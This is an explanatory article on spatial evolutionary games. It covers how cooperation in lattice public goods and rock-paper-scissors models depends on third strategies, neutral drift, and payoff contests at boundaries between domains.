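# How cooperation can depend on a third strategy: boundaries and cyclic dominance in spatial evolutionary games

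## How a public goods game is played on a lattice

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population when players inherit or copy successful ones, without assuming that anyone works out the best move. In a spatial evolutionary game, players occupy fixed positions on a lattice or network, play only with those nearby, and tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. The subject developed in biology and economics, but its methods resemble those of statistical physics, and *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, reviews the similarities. Much of the research is about how cooperation survives when free riders earn higher payoffs than contributors, which can depend on what other strategies are present.

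*Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2017) simulates a game with four strategies. Cooperators pay into a common pool, and defectors pay nothing but take a share. Punishers pay into the pool and also bear a small cost to fine defectors. Excluders pay in and bear a large cost to detect defectors and shut them out of the group's return. When cooperators and punishers faced defectors on a lattice of 100 by 100 players, defectors held every site after about 100 rounds. The same thing happened just as fast when cooperators and excluders faced them. When punishers and excluders were both present, with every fine and cost unchanged, the defectors were gone after about 4,000 rounds, even though neither strategy had stopped them without the other.

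### One group of five

In the basic public goods game, five players form a group. Each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pool and each defector contributes nothing. The pool grows by a factor r, called the synergy factor, and the five players share it equally whether or not they contributed. If the group contains N cooperators, a defector earns rN/5 and a cooperator earns rN/5 − 1.

If r = 3 and a group has three cooperators and two defectors, the pool of 3 becomes 9 and each player's share is 1.8. Defectors keep all of it, while cooperators are left with 0.8 after subtracting their contribution of 1. If one cooperator switched to defection, the multiplied pool would shrink to 6 and every share to 1.2. The switch would raise that player's earnings from 0.8 to 1.2 and reduce those of the other four players by 0.6 each. Yet five cooperators would earn 2 each, while five defectors would earn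 nothing. In general, a player gets back r/5 of each unit they contribute. Contributing is therefore a personal loss whenever r is below 5, although the group gains whenever r exceeds 1.

In a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, cooperators die out if r is below 5 and take over if it is above 5. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard equation for the share x of cooperators, in which x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times cooperators' average payoff minus defectors'. When groups form at random, that difference in payoffs is r/5 − 1, whatever the value of x.

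### Five groups and a copying rule

On a square lattice, each player has four nearest neighbours, and the edges wrap around so that nobody sits at a border. Each player forms a group with their four neighbours, so everyone belongs to five groups, one centred on themselves and four centred on their neighbours. A player's payoff is the sum of their earnings from all five.

Two players who are not neighbours can still share a group, and Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) showed in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* that these indirect links change how cooperation responds to noise. A player's payoff depends on the strategies of twelve others, all within two steps. When two neighbours compare payoffs, the result depends on sixteen players besides themselves, and a third strategy held by any of the sixteen can change it.

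Strategies spread by imitation. The simulation picks a player at random, then one of that player's four neighbours, and works out both payoffs. The player copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

w = 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]).

K measures noise, or how loosely copying follows earnings. As K approaches zero, players copy a neighbour only if the neighbour earns more. When K is very large, they copy with a probability close to 0.5 whatever the payoffs. Most of the models discussed here use K = 0.5, so a player copies a neighbour who earns 1 more with probability 0.88, one who earns the same with probability 0.5, and one who earns 1 less with probability 0.12. Perc (2017), in *High-performance parallel computing in the classroom using the public goods game*, attributes the occasional bad choice to errors of judgement, imperfect information and outside influences.

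One such comparison is an elementary step. A Monte Carlo step (MCS) consists of as many elementary steps as there are players, so each player has on average one chance to change strategy. The "rounds" in the opening example are Monte Carlo steps, so 4,000 rounds on a lattice of 10,000 players amount to 40 million comparisons. Players can't imitate a strategy that nobody holds, so a strategy that dies out can't return unless the model adds mutation.

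### Why cooperators survive below r = 5

On the lattice, cooperators do much better than in a well-mixed population. At K = 0.5 they persist alongside defectors once r exceeds about 3.74, and they eliminate defectors above about 5.49, according to Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*. Physicists call each of these long-run outcomes a phase, meaning the set of strategies that persist at given parameter values. The basic game thus has a defector phase, a mixed phase and a cooperator phase. Perc located the lower threshold at 3.7443 by simulating lattices of 2,048 by 2,048 players for up to three million MCS. The share of cooperators grows continuously from zero at that point and reaches one half at r = 3.98. (Smaller lattices blur the transition.)

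Cooperators survive through network reciprocity, which means that they cluster and so mostly share groups with one another. Imitation alone produces these clusters, because a copied strategy always appears next to its source. The lattice soon breaks up into domains, which are connected areas that each hold one strategy or one stable mixture of strategies. A boundary, also called an interface or front, is the line where two domains meet. Copying has no effect inside a domain of a single strategy, because every player there already uses that strategy.

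Where cooperators and defectors meet along a straight boundary, a cooperator at the edge belongs to five groups that receive 18 contributions in total, including its own five, so it earns 18r/5 − 5. The defector opposite belongs to five groups that receive 7 in total, so it earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more when r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27. At r = 3, the cooperator earns 5.8 and the defector earns 4.2.

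The threshold is 3.74 rather than 2.27 because the line between cooperators and defectors does not stay straight. If a cooperator's strategy spreads to the defector's site directly in front at r = 3, the new cooperator sticks out from the line and earns 2.2. That is more than the 1.8 earned by the defector ahead of it, but the defectors on either side are now next to more contributors and earn 5.4, so they will probably undo the advance. Whether cooperators gain ground overall depends on how often each of these shapes occurs, and nobody has found a way to work that out from the payoffs.

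The lattice can also protect defectors. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4r, while each cooperator beside it earns 4.6r − 5, so the defector earns more as long as r is below 8.3. Defectors can therefore persist somewhat above r = 5, where they would die out in a well-mixed population.

The threshold of 3.74 applies to one version of the game. *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, by Szabó and Hauert, reports a threshold of 4.526 for a model in which players collect payoffs only from the group centred on themselves, noise is lower (K = 0.1) and changing strategy carries a small cost. Still, 3.74 is a useful benchmark for the models that follow, most of which use five groups and K = 0.5. Szolnoki and Chen's first case has r = 2, far below that benchmark. At that value, cooperators earn less than defectors even along a straight boundary (2.2 against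 2.8), and they cannot survive by clustering alone.

### Second-order free riders

Punishment and exclusion, the apparent remedies for free riding, create a second version of the same dilemma. Players who punish or exclude defectors reduce their own payoff, while cooperators who contribute to the pool but do neither still benefit. These cooperators are called second-order free riders.

In the opening case, the fine of 0.6 is the most a defector can lose in one group, when all four other members are punishers, so each punisher reduces each defector's payoff by 0.15. The cost of 0.01 scales in the same way, so a punisher loses 0.0025 for each defector it punishes. In a group of two defectors, two cooperators and one punisher at r = 2, each member's share of the pool is 1.2. The defectors earn by far the most, 1.05 after the fine, while the cooperators earn 0.2 and the punisher slightly less,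 0.195.

If an excluder replaces one of the cooperators, the defectors lose their share but still pay the fine, so they end up with −0.15. The remaining cooperator earns 1 and the punisher 0.995. The excluder's cost of 2.4 works out at 0.6 per defector, so it pays 1.2 to keep two defectors out and earns −0.2, the lowest payoff in the group.

*Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) describes how punishment fails in a well-mixed population. Cooperators spread at the expense of punishers, even though they need punishers to survive, and defectors then win. On a lattice this need not happen, because cooperators and punishers may settle in separate clusters, where each group competes with defectors instead of with the other.

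### What happens once defectors are gone

Punishers and excluders pay their extra costs only when there are defectors to punish or exclude. Once the last defector disappears, cooperators, punishers and excluders all earn r − 1 in every group. With no payoff difference, the imitation rule makes a player copy a neighbour's strategy with probability 1/2. The shares of the strategies then change by chance alone, which is called neutral drift.

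This process is the well-studied voter model, in which a randomly chosen site adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. When two neighbours differ, each is equally likely to convert the other, so the share of each type stays constant on average over many runs. Every run on a finite lattice ends with one type holding all the sites, so a type's chance of taking over must equal its starting share, as Tartaglia, Cugliandolo and Picco (2015) explain in *Percolation and coarsening in the bidimensional voter model*. If punishers hold 80 per cent of the sites when the last defector disappears, they take over in 80 per cent of runs. Their takeover is therefore no further evidence that punishing is advantageous, because they gained whatever advantage they had while defectors were still present.

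Drift is also extremely slow. The formula that Tartaglia and colleagues use for a very large lattice, starting from an even random mixture of two types, implies that about 21 per cent of neighbouring pairs still differ after 100 steps, 13 per cent after 10,000 and 9 per cent after a million. In their simulations, a lattice 160 sites wide needed about 60,000 steps on average to reach a single type. The time grows roughly as L² ln L, where L is the width, so a lattice ten times as wide would take about 145 times as long. (The game itself runs at half this speed, because a player copies an equal earner only half the time.)

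The slowness comes from a lack of surface tension at the boundaries. In many physical systems, surface tension shortens boundaries, so small islands shrink and vanish. Dornic, Chaté and colleagues (2001), in *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension*, showed that the voter model lacks this force, so the edge of a large island grows ragged and the island slowly disintegrates. Someone who stops a simulation a few thousand steps after the last defector has gone will see an unstable patchwork of cooperators, punishers and excluders that looks stable.

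### What can be derived and what needs simulation

The voter-model results and the well-mixed threshold of r = 5 are derived mathematically, while the threshold of 3.74 and the lattice results for three and four strategies come from simulation. Approximations that track only pairs of neighbours can be very inaccurate here. For Szabó and Hauert's model, the pair approximation gave a threshold of 2.694, compared with 4.526 in simulation, because it leaves out correlations among larger sets of players.

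Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, track each player together with the number of cooperators around it. They study a random network in which everyone has four neighbours and collects payoff from a single group. For very strong noise, they derive that the population switches directly from all defectors to all cooperators at r = 5. Without noise, they show that the outcome can change only where 5/r is a whole number, and cooperators begin to survive at r = 2.5 in both their equations and their simulations. At intermediate noise, they need numerical solutions.

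Exact results exist mainly for weak selection, where payoffs barely influence copying. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews these results and reports that the largest population treated this way has about 5,000 players, whereas an ordinary laptop can simulate 160,000. Selection is much stronger in the games in this literature, where K = 0.5 and payoffs differ by several units across a boundary. The case for a cooperative strategy that succeeds only when a third strategy is present therefore rests on simulations and on arguments about what happens where domains meet.

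## How a third strategy can reverse who beats whom

A third strategy can change the outcome of a contest between two others. The effect is easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other, and there are no pools, fines or costs to track.

In most spatial versions of that game, two neighbours meet and one replaces the other with a fixed probability, regardless of who else is nearby. Szolnoki, Vukov and Perc (2014), in *From pairwise to group interactions in games of cyclic dominance*, turned these probabilities into payoffs that a player could collect from several neighbours before competing with one of them. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review of the field, called group interactions in such games "basically unexplored".

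The three strategies are numbered 0, 1 and 2. Strategy 0 beats 2 at rate δ0, strategy 1 beats 0 at rate δ1, and strategy 2 beats 1 at rate δ2. In each encounter the winner earns its own rate and the loser loses the same amount:

| Payoff to | against 0 | against 1 | against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 0 | 0 | −δ1 | δ0 |
| Strategy 1 | δ1 | 0 | −δ2 |
| Strategy 2 | −δ0 | δ2 | 0 |

A player invades a neighbour at a rate proportional to half the difference between their payoffs. If a player of strategy 0 and a player of strategy 2 play only each other, they earn δ0 and −δ0, so half the difference is δ0, the rate in the ordinary game. In two further versions, players add up their payoffs from several neighbours, the four nearest in one version and those four plus the four diagonal ones in the other. The simulations used lattices of 400 by 400 players, with δ2 fixed at 1 and the other two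 rates between 0.2 and 1.

### A boundary lined with bystanders

Szolnoki, Vukov and Perc placed domains of two strategies side by side and measured how fast the stronger one spread. They then repeated the test with small blocks of the third strategy along the boundary. The players in these blocks could neither invade nor be invaded, so they could affect the contest only through their neighbors' payoffs.

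One test used δ0 = 0.25, δ1 = 0.98 and δ2 = 1. Suppose a player of strategy 0 faces a player of strategy 2 across the boundary, and each has only its own kind on its other three sides. Players of the same strategy earn nothing from each other, so strategy 0 has 0.25, strategy 2 has −0.25, and strategy 0 leads by 0.5. If one of those three neighbours is replaced by a player of strategy 1 on each side of the boundary, the player of strategy 0 loses 0.98 to its new neighbour and the player of strategy 2 gains 1. The lead becomes 0.5 − 1.98 = −1.48, so strategy 2 now invades strategy 0, even though strategy 0 beats it one against one.

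The same calculation for all three contests gives:

| Contest | Third strategy | Winner's lead without it | Lead with one third-party neighbour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.48 |
| 1 against 0 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.71 |
| 2 against 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.77 |

In a loop of three, the third strategy beats the predator and loses to the prey, so it always lowers the predator's payoff and raises the prey's. If predator and prey each have one neighbour playing the third strategy, the predator's lead is three times its own rate minus the sum of all three rates. The predator therefore keeps its advantage only if its rate is above the average, which here is 0.74. The leads in the three contests add up to zero, so unless all the rates are equal, at least one contest is reversed.

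This is an illustration, since the number of third-party neighbours varies from player to player as the boundary moves, but the simulation showed the same pattern. With these rates and four-neighbour payoffs, the third strategy slowed 1's advance against 0 and made 0 retreat from 2 instead of advancing. In a second test, with eight-neighbour payoffs, δ0 = 0.76 and δ1 = 0.70, the third strategy slowed 2's advance against 1 and again made 0 lose ground to 2. The average rate in that test is 0.82, so a strategy can be fairly strong one against one and still have its advance reversed.

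With only two strategies present, larger neighbourhoods can change the speed of invasion but not its direction, because a predator's neighbours never lower its payoff and a prey's neighbours never raise its payoff. With eight neighbours, a player on a straight boundary faces three opponents instead of one, and the predator advanced faster than it did with pair payoffs.

The blocks of bystanders were arranged to make the effect large. In ordinary simulations, where all three strategies could spread, the effect changed which strategy was most common. For example, when δ0 was large, group payoffs could make strategy 1 the most common and strategy 2 the rarest. This order did not occur in a well-mixed population or with pair payoffs. At other rates, the order stayed the same and boundaries moved at almost the same speed as before. Results were very similar on a lattice where everyone has six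 neighbours.

Biologists often measure how strongly species compete by testing two at a time. Szolnoki, Vukov and Perc point out that such measurements may not reliably predict what happens when a third species is nearby.

### Why group games always involve third parties

Physicists call it a multi-point interaction when the outcome of a contest between two neighbours depends on other players. This can happen only if the contestants' payoffs also come from those other players. In the version with pair payoffs, bystanders did not affect the speed of the boundary, because neither contestant earned or lost anything from them. A third strategy cannot change which of two neighbours wins in such a game, though it can still matter by taking up space or wiping out a competitor.

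The contestants add up ordinary two-player payoffs and compare the totals, so the reversal needs no special rule for three players at once. Palombi, Ferriani and Toti (2020), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of a variant of the cyclic Lotka–Volterra model*, note that the 2014 game can be rewritten as a set of reactions among many players, whose rates all follow from the original pairwise rates.

Public goods games always work this way, because every payoff comes from whole groups. On the square lattice described earlier, a player shares two groups with each neighbour, two with each diagonal player and one with each player two steps away in a straight line. A player's payoff therefore depends as much on a diagonal player as on a neighbour, although diagonal players cannot copy each other.

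In Szolnoki and Chen's game at r = 2, a cooperator on a straight boundary earns 2.2 and the defector opposite earns 2.8. Suppose the contributors to the left and right of that cooperator are punishers. Each shares two groups with both the cooperator and the defector, so their contributions benefit the two equally. But each also fines the defector 0.15 in both groups, which lowers the defector's payoff to 2.2, the same as the cooperator's. If the player directly behind the cooperator is also a punisher, it shares one group with the defector and fines the defector another 0.15. The cooperator then earns 2.2 to the defector's 2.05, without having paid for any punishment.

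That calculation covers one pair of players on a straight boundary. In the simulation, defectors still took over the whole lattice from cooperators and punishers at this value of r, so a few favourable contests are not enough for those two strategies to prevail.

### Links between players who are not neighbours

Indirect links matter even when there are only two strategies. In 2009, Szolnoki and colleagues tested this with cooperators and defectors on several lattices, first in groups of two and then in groups of a player and all its neighbours. They varied K, the noise in copying, and recorded how large r had to be for cooperators to survive.

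With groups of two, the result depended on whether the lattice contained overlapping triangles, meaning that two neighbours of the same player are often neighbours of each other. On the square lattice, which has no triangles, cooperators survived at the lowest r when noise was moderate. When noise was very low or very high, they needed r = 2, the same as in a well-mixed population, so the lattice gave them no advantage. On the triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours, the r that cooperators needed to survive fell as noise decreased.

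With groups of five, the square lattice behaved like the triangular one. Its connections had not changed, but belonging to the same group now linked players who were not neighbours, which in effect filled in the missing triangles. A honeycomb lattice with groups of four and a random network with groups of five changed in the same way. The triangular lattice, which already had triangles, provided a check on this explanation. Moving from groups of two to groups of seven shifted its thresholds but did not change how they depended on noise.

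These extra links have mixed effects on cooperators. On the square lattice, larger groups lowered the value of r relative to group size that cooperators needed to survive, but slightly raised the value they needed to eliminate defectors. Perc and colleagues conclude that noise has at most a secondary role in group games. This gives some support for using a single noise value, such as K = 0.5, in models, although the evidence comes from games with two strategies.

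In *Public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su (2024) derive mathematically the value of r above which a single cooperator is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone. Their formula works for any network under weak selection. They too trace part of the difference between public goods games and two-player games to links with neighbours' neighbours.

The difference can be large on a star network, in which one central player is connected to many others who have no connections among themselves. Cooperation cannot become established there in a two-player game in which cooperators give up some of their own payoff to benefit a partner. In the public goods game, selection favours cooperation on a large star whenever r exceeds 4. Wang and Su also find that triangles help cooperators noticeably only under a different updating rule, in which a player dies and its neighbours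 compete for the empty site. Under that rule, players compete with others two steps away, the same distance over which they affect each other's payoffs. When players copy a neighbour, as in most of the models discussed here, triangles make little difference at weak selection.

### When a third strategy blocks an invasion

In the games described so far, a third strategy shifts the advantage between the other two by changing payoffs. It can also stop one from invading the other. In *Vortices determine the dynamics of biodiversity in cyclical interactions with protection spillovers*, Szolnoki and Perc (2015) simulate rock-paper-scissors with the added rule that a player cannot be invaded if any of its four neighbours holds the strategy that beats the attacker. Rock normally invades scissors, but it cannot invade a scissors player who has paper next to it.

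The rule was inspired by bacteria. *Coexistence rules for small, antagonistically interacting microbial communities* describes how a strain that breaks down an antibiotic can shield sensitive strains nearby. Paper shields scissors from rock in the same way, but this protection is easily lost because scissors also invades paper. A scissors player that replaces a neighbouring paper player may remove its own protection.

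What happens next depends on the points where domains of all three strategies meet. Szabó, Santos and Mendes (1999), in *Vortex dynamics in a three-state model under cyclic dominance*, studied these points in the ordinary game. They call a point a vortex if the strategies around it appear clockwise in the order A, B, C, and an antivortex if the order is A, C, B. The two kinds alternate along the edge of any enclosed domain.

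In the ordinary game, vortices wander, and a vortex and an antivortex that meet destroy each other. Because each strategy advances into the next, the boundaries around a vortex wind into a spiral with narrow arms, and a new vortex and antivortex can appear where two arms touch. The number of vortices settles at a level where gains and losses balance. When Szabó and colleagues made each side equally likely to win, which turns the game into the voter model, too few new pairs formed, so the vortices died out and one strategy eventually filled the lattice.

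With the protection rule, the three strategies around a vortex shield one another, and the vortex stays where it is. If there are few vortices, each sends out invasion waves like those in the ordinary game. If there are many, the waves collide and leave small patches where no player can invade another. One such patch consists of stripes one player wide, repeating in the order rock, paper, scissors. Every player in it is next to both of the other strategies, so whichever one attacks, the other protects the player. Once such a patch forms, it can grow until the whole lattice is frozen.

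Szolnoki and Perc placed 80 vortices at random on a lattice of 120 by 120 players, and it froze within 600 Monte Carlo steps. A completely random start, which contains many vortices, also froze quickly, but a start with just two vortex–antivortex pairs led to endless waves. Each strategy held a third of the sites in both the frozen and the moving state, so the shares alone can't distinguish the two. Larger lattices froze at lower initial densities of vortices.

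A fixed vortex can also preserve strategies that would otherwise disappear. In another version of the game, 22 per cent of attempted invasions targeted a player chosen from anywhere on the lattice. In the ordinary game, that much long-distance contact makes the three strategies take turns being the most common across the whole lattice, in swings so large that only one survives. With the protection rule and a single vortex at the start, all three survived.

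### A changed contest need not favour cooperation

A third strategy does not necessarily help cooperators. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy is cooperative, and the third strategy helps whichever of the other two is weaker. Even this help can harm the strategies involved.

*Neutral species facilitate coexistence among cyclically competing species* (Lu, She and colleagues, 2026) adds a neutral fourth species to three that prey on one another in a loop. The neutral species takes no part in predation, but it changes how fast the others prey on one another nearby. The predation rate is exp(Kρ), where ρ is the share of neighbouring sites that the neutral species holds and K is a constant unrelated to noise. If the neutral species holds half of those sites, predation runs at 0.22 times its usual rate for K = −3 and 4.5 times for K = 3. Because the rate is never negative, the neutral species can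 slow or speed up an invasion but cannot reverse it.

At K = −1, the neutral species protected the other three by suppressing predation, and none of them died out. But it also reproduces into empty sites, and at K = −3 it took over most of the lattice. The probability that at least one of the other three would die out reached 0.49 at some levels of mobility. At K = −5, extinction was certain over a wide range of mobility levels.

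Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023), in *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma*, study a third strategy that is itself partly cooperative. Quasi-cooperators make less effort than cooperators and are less vulnerable to defectors. Earlier work had found that they help to contain defectors in a well-mixed population. On a lattice, defectors took over in a much larger share of the 14,641 parameter combinations tested than in a well-mixed population, although clustering should have made defectors even easier to contain.

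The reason is the payoffs between quasi-cooperators and defectors. In one part of the range that Lee and colleagues examined, when a defector meets a quasi-cooperator, the defector earns 1 and the quasi-cooperator earns 0.1. Two quasi-cooperators earn 0.5 each, and two defectors earn nothing. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to the other. This is a snowdrift game, which favours a mixture of the two strategies over compact clusters of either. Players who imitate their neighbours tend to end up surrounded by others using the same strategy, which makes such a mixture hard to form.

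With the same payoffs, replacing a cooperative neighbour with a quasi-cooperative one helps cooperators against defectors, since it lowers an adjacent cooperator's payoff by 0.1 and an adjacent defector's by 0.2. This small advantage does not save the cooperators, because defectors do so well against quasi-cooperators. When Lee and colleagues let players try other strategies instead of imitating neighbours, all three strategies survived.

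A third strategy can also beat defectors and then take the place of cooperators. Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, adds players who solve the problem for themselves instead of contributing or free-riding, as someone might respond to climate change by moving to a safer place. In one version, two cooperators earn 1 each, and a defector earns 1.6 from a cooperator, who loses 0.16. Two defectors earn nothing. A player with an individual solution earns 0.38 with any neighbour, and a cooperator or defector earns the same next to such a player as next to a defector.

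The individual solution therefore helps cooperators by displacing defectors, who earn little once few cooperators are nearby to exploit. It does not improve a cooperator's payoff relative to a defector's. On a lattice without mutation, this displacement was enough for clusters of cooperators to spread and take over in every run.

This result did not hold when Takesue allowed mutation, giving players a one in 10,000 chance per update of switching to a random strategy. Defectors kept reappearing inside the clusters of cooperators and stopped them from growing. The individual solution beat the defectors in turn and came to dominate the population, with each player earning about 1.5 from four neighbours instead of the 4 they would have earned by cooperating. Mutation also made full cooperation collapse at many other settings, even at a probability of one in 100 million.

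## Why the outcome is decided at boundaries between domains

Because copying changes nothing inside a domain of a single strategy, strategies gain or lose ground only where two domains meet.

Suppose cooperators fill one half of a 100 by 100 lattice and defectors fill the other half. Because the lattice's edges wrap around, there are two straight boundaries between the domains, and only 400 of the 10,000 players have a neighbour with the other strategy. At r = 3, a cooperator deep inside its domain earns 10 and a defector deep inside its domain earns nothing, but those two never compare payoffs. Only players at the boundaries compare payoffs with players of the other strategy, so a third strategy has to be near a boundary to change the result.

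This argument depends on imitation. In Takesue's simulations with mutation, new defectors appeared inside cooperative clusters, and each one created a new boundary.

### How the shape of a boundary changes the contest

A cooperator pays 5 in total to its five groups and gets back r/5 for each contribution, or r altogether. The rest of its income comes from other players. If its groups receive a contributions from others and the groups of a neighbouring defector receive b, the cooperator earns r(a + 5)/5 − 5 and the defector earns rb/5. The cooperator therefore earns more when

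r > 25/(5 + a − b).

On a straight boundary, a is 18 and b is 7, which gives the threshold of 2.27 worked out earlier. At the corner of a square block of cooperators, the corner player has two cooperative neighbours instead of three, and a falls to 13. The defector next to it also has fewer contributors nearby, so b falls to 5. The cooperator then earns 2.6r − 5 and the defector earns r, so the cooperator earns more only when r is above 3.125.

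The same formula covers other boundary shapes, such as steps and bumps. A step is where the boundary shifts by one row, so the last cooperator in the extra row stands next to the first defector in that row. A bump is a single cooperator sticking out from a straight boundary.

| Where the two players meet | a | b | r the cooperator needs | Cooperator's lead at r = 3.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary | 13 | 7 | 2.27 | 3.23 |
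| Front of a bump | 7 | 3 | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Corner of a square block | 8 | 5 | 3.125 | 0.98 |
| Step | 10 | 10 | 5 | −1.26 |
| Side of a bump | 7 | 9 | 8.33 | −2.76 |

At a step in the boundary, the cooperator and the defector each receive ten contributions from others. Clustering therefore gives the cooperator no advantage there, and it needs r above 5 to earn more than the defector, as in a well-mixed population.

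The simulated survival threshold of 3.74 is higher than the values for a straight boundary and a corner but lower than the value for a step. At r = 3.74, cooperators lead along flat stretches, but defectors lead at steps and at the sides of bumps. Close to the threshold, cooperators are also scarce and live in small clusters, which have few long straight edges.

Because copying is partly random, a straight boundary soon becomes irregular, and the irregularities tend to favor defectors. When a cooperator's strategy advances, it leaves a bump that the defectors on either side tend to undo. When a defector's strategy advances by one site, it leaves a notch, and the defector in the notch earns more than the cooperators on either side unless r exceeds 8.33.

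In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) used the contest at a step to estimate when cooperators die out, because they judged that this contest does most to move a boundary. For plain cooperators the estimate is r = 5, well above the 3.748 they found by simulation. The estimate leaves out other contests at the same step. The defector there also has a cooperative neighbour in the full row behind, who earns 4r − 5 against the defector's 2r, and so earns more when r exceeds 2.5. These other contests help to explain why cooperators can survive below r = 5.

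### Evidence that rough boundaries hurt cooperators

Stripes make it possible to watch a boundary roughen. In *Coevolutionary success-driven multigames* (2014), Szolnoki and Perc used a two-player game in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. They set T at 1.3 and arranged the two strategies in stripes 20 players wide on a lattice of 1,000 by 1,000. (*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) also uses striped starts to isolate what happens at a flat boundary.)

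At first cooperators gained ground at every setting. The boundaries soon became irregular, and at some settings defectors advanced and eventually took over. This reversal is consistent with the payoffs, since a cooperator on a straight boundary earns 3 and the defector opposite earns 1.3, but at a step the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 2.6.

The settings differed in a rule that weakened successful defectors. If a defector's last payoff exceeded a threshold, its T fell to 1.01 in the next round. Defectors won with thresholds of 3 and 4, which do not affect a defector that earns 2.6 at a step. A threshold of 2 would reduce that defector's payoff to 2.02, almost equal to the cooperator's. When the threshold was low enough, cooperators kept advancing even after the boundary roughened.

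If irregular boundaries harm cooperators, smoothing them should help, even when the smoothing itself favours neither strategy. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, added conformists, who ignore payoffs and adopt the strategy most of their neighbours use. In a population of only conformists, cooperation and defection were equally likely to take over.

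When all players copied higher earners, defectors took over once T exceeded 1.037. When enough of the players were conformists instead, cooperators dominated up to a T of about 1.5. Conformists remove bumps and notches from the boundaries between domains, because a player who sticks out has three neighbours of the other strategy and switches to it. This smoothing acts like surface tension, which the voter model lacks.

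At a step in the boundary, a conformist has two neighbours of each kind and chooses at random, so the players who care about payoffs determine which way the boundary moves. A defector there earns 2T and can copy a cooperator in the row behind who earns 3. A cooperator there earns 2 and can copy a defector who earns 2T. The payoff gaps, 3 − 2T and 2T − 2, are equal at T = 1.25, so this simple calculation predicts that cooperators advance when T is below that value. Cooperators did better than this in the simulations, but the calculation shows how they can spread even when T is above 1.

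The evidence is less direct for the public goods game. In *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, Perc and Szolnoki (2012) started simulations from a rough boundary at r = 2.8. Punishers who levied a constant fine lost the whole lattice to defectors. When cooperators raised their fines wherever defectors had just advanced, the boundary straightened and the defectors died out. But the fines differed as well as the boundary's shape, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

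Shape also matters in two-player games, according to *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026). In its model, each player has eight neighbours. A cooperator in the middle of one side of a 3 by 3 block earns 5, while the defector just outside earns 3T, so the block can grow as long as T is below 1.67. But irregular clusters stop growing or become unstable when T is above about 1.60. The number of places from which cooperation can spread then falls about a hundredfold, even though solid blocks can still grow.

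*From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) derives separate payoff thresholds for straight stripes, kinks and the cores of clusters. Which threshold matters depends on the starting conditions. If half the players cooperate at the start, some clusters are thick enough to contain cooperators with four cooperative neighbours, and the outcome depends partly on whether defectors can erode those cores. If cooperators are rare at the start, their clusters are too thin to have such cores.

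### Why small islands shrink

The edge of a small island curves sharply, so a larger share of the players along it stand at corners and steps. Szolnoki and Chen measured the effect of curvature at r = 3.8, using only excluders and defectors. They placed a round island of excluders in a lattice of defectors and recorded whether it grew or shrank, with 100 runs for each radius.

An island of a given radius grew if the cost of exclusion was below a sharply defined critical value and shrank if it was above. This critical value rose with the radius, approaching 6.749, the value for a straight boundary.

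Curvature matters so much because it changes how many payments an excluder makes. Before paying for exclusion, an excluder earns 14 from its five groups at r = 3.8, while excluded defectors earn nothing. The excluder pays a quarter of the exclusion cost for each defector in each group. On a straight boundary it makes seven payments, so it earns more than the defectors if the cost is below 8. At a step it makes ten payments and the limit is 5.6, and at a corner it makes twelve and the limit is 4.67. The measured value of 6.749 lies between the limits for a straight boundary and a step, as one might expect if an initially straight boundary becomes rough.

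Curvature also explains why the size of the simulated population can change the result. At an exclusion cost of about 6.15, a lattice 60 players wide was equally likely to end up with only excluders or only defectors, but excluders always won on lattices more than 200 players wide. Excluders can lose on a small lattice because it has no room for an island whose edge is nearly straight. An outcome that appears only because the simulated population is too small is called a finite-size effect.

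The starting pattern also mattered. When Szolnoki and Chen started with patches of each strategy instead of a random mixture, much smaller lattices gave results close to those of a very large one. From a random start, excluders first have to survive long enough to form a large island by chance.

Defectors can also do worse in a larger cluster. In the single-group game that Takiguchi and Nemoto study, a lone defector with four cooperative neighbours earns 4r/5, which is 1 more than each neighbour earns, whatever the value of r. If one neighbour copies it, the two defectors earn 3r/5 each, while a cooperator next to one of them earns 4r/5 − 1, which is more if r exceeds 5. In that case, a lone defector can spread to a neighbouring site, but the resulting pair earns too little to keep it.

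### Strategies that survive only in certain places

Because payoffs depend on neighbors, a strategy may survive in only one part of the lattice. In *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) added rewarding cooperators, who contribute to the pool and also pay to reward the other contributors in their groups. Plain cooperators collect these rewards without giving any, which makes them second-order free riders. In each group, a rewarding cooperator pays γ/4 for each other contributor, who receives β/4.

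At r = 2, a plain cooperator on a straight boundary earns 2.2 and the defector opposite earns 2.8. Suppose β = 0.8 and the cooperator's neighbours to the left and right are rewarding cooperators. Each shares two groups with the plain cooperator and gives it 0.2 in both, which raises its payoff to 3.0. The defector receives no reward, so the plain cooperator now earns more. If plain cooperators replace those two neighbours, its payoff drops back to 2.2, below the defector's.

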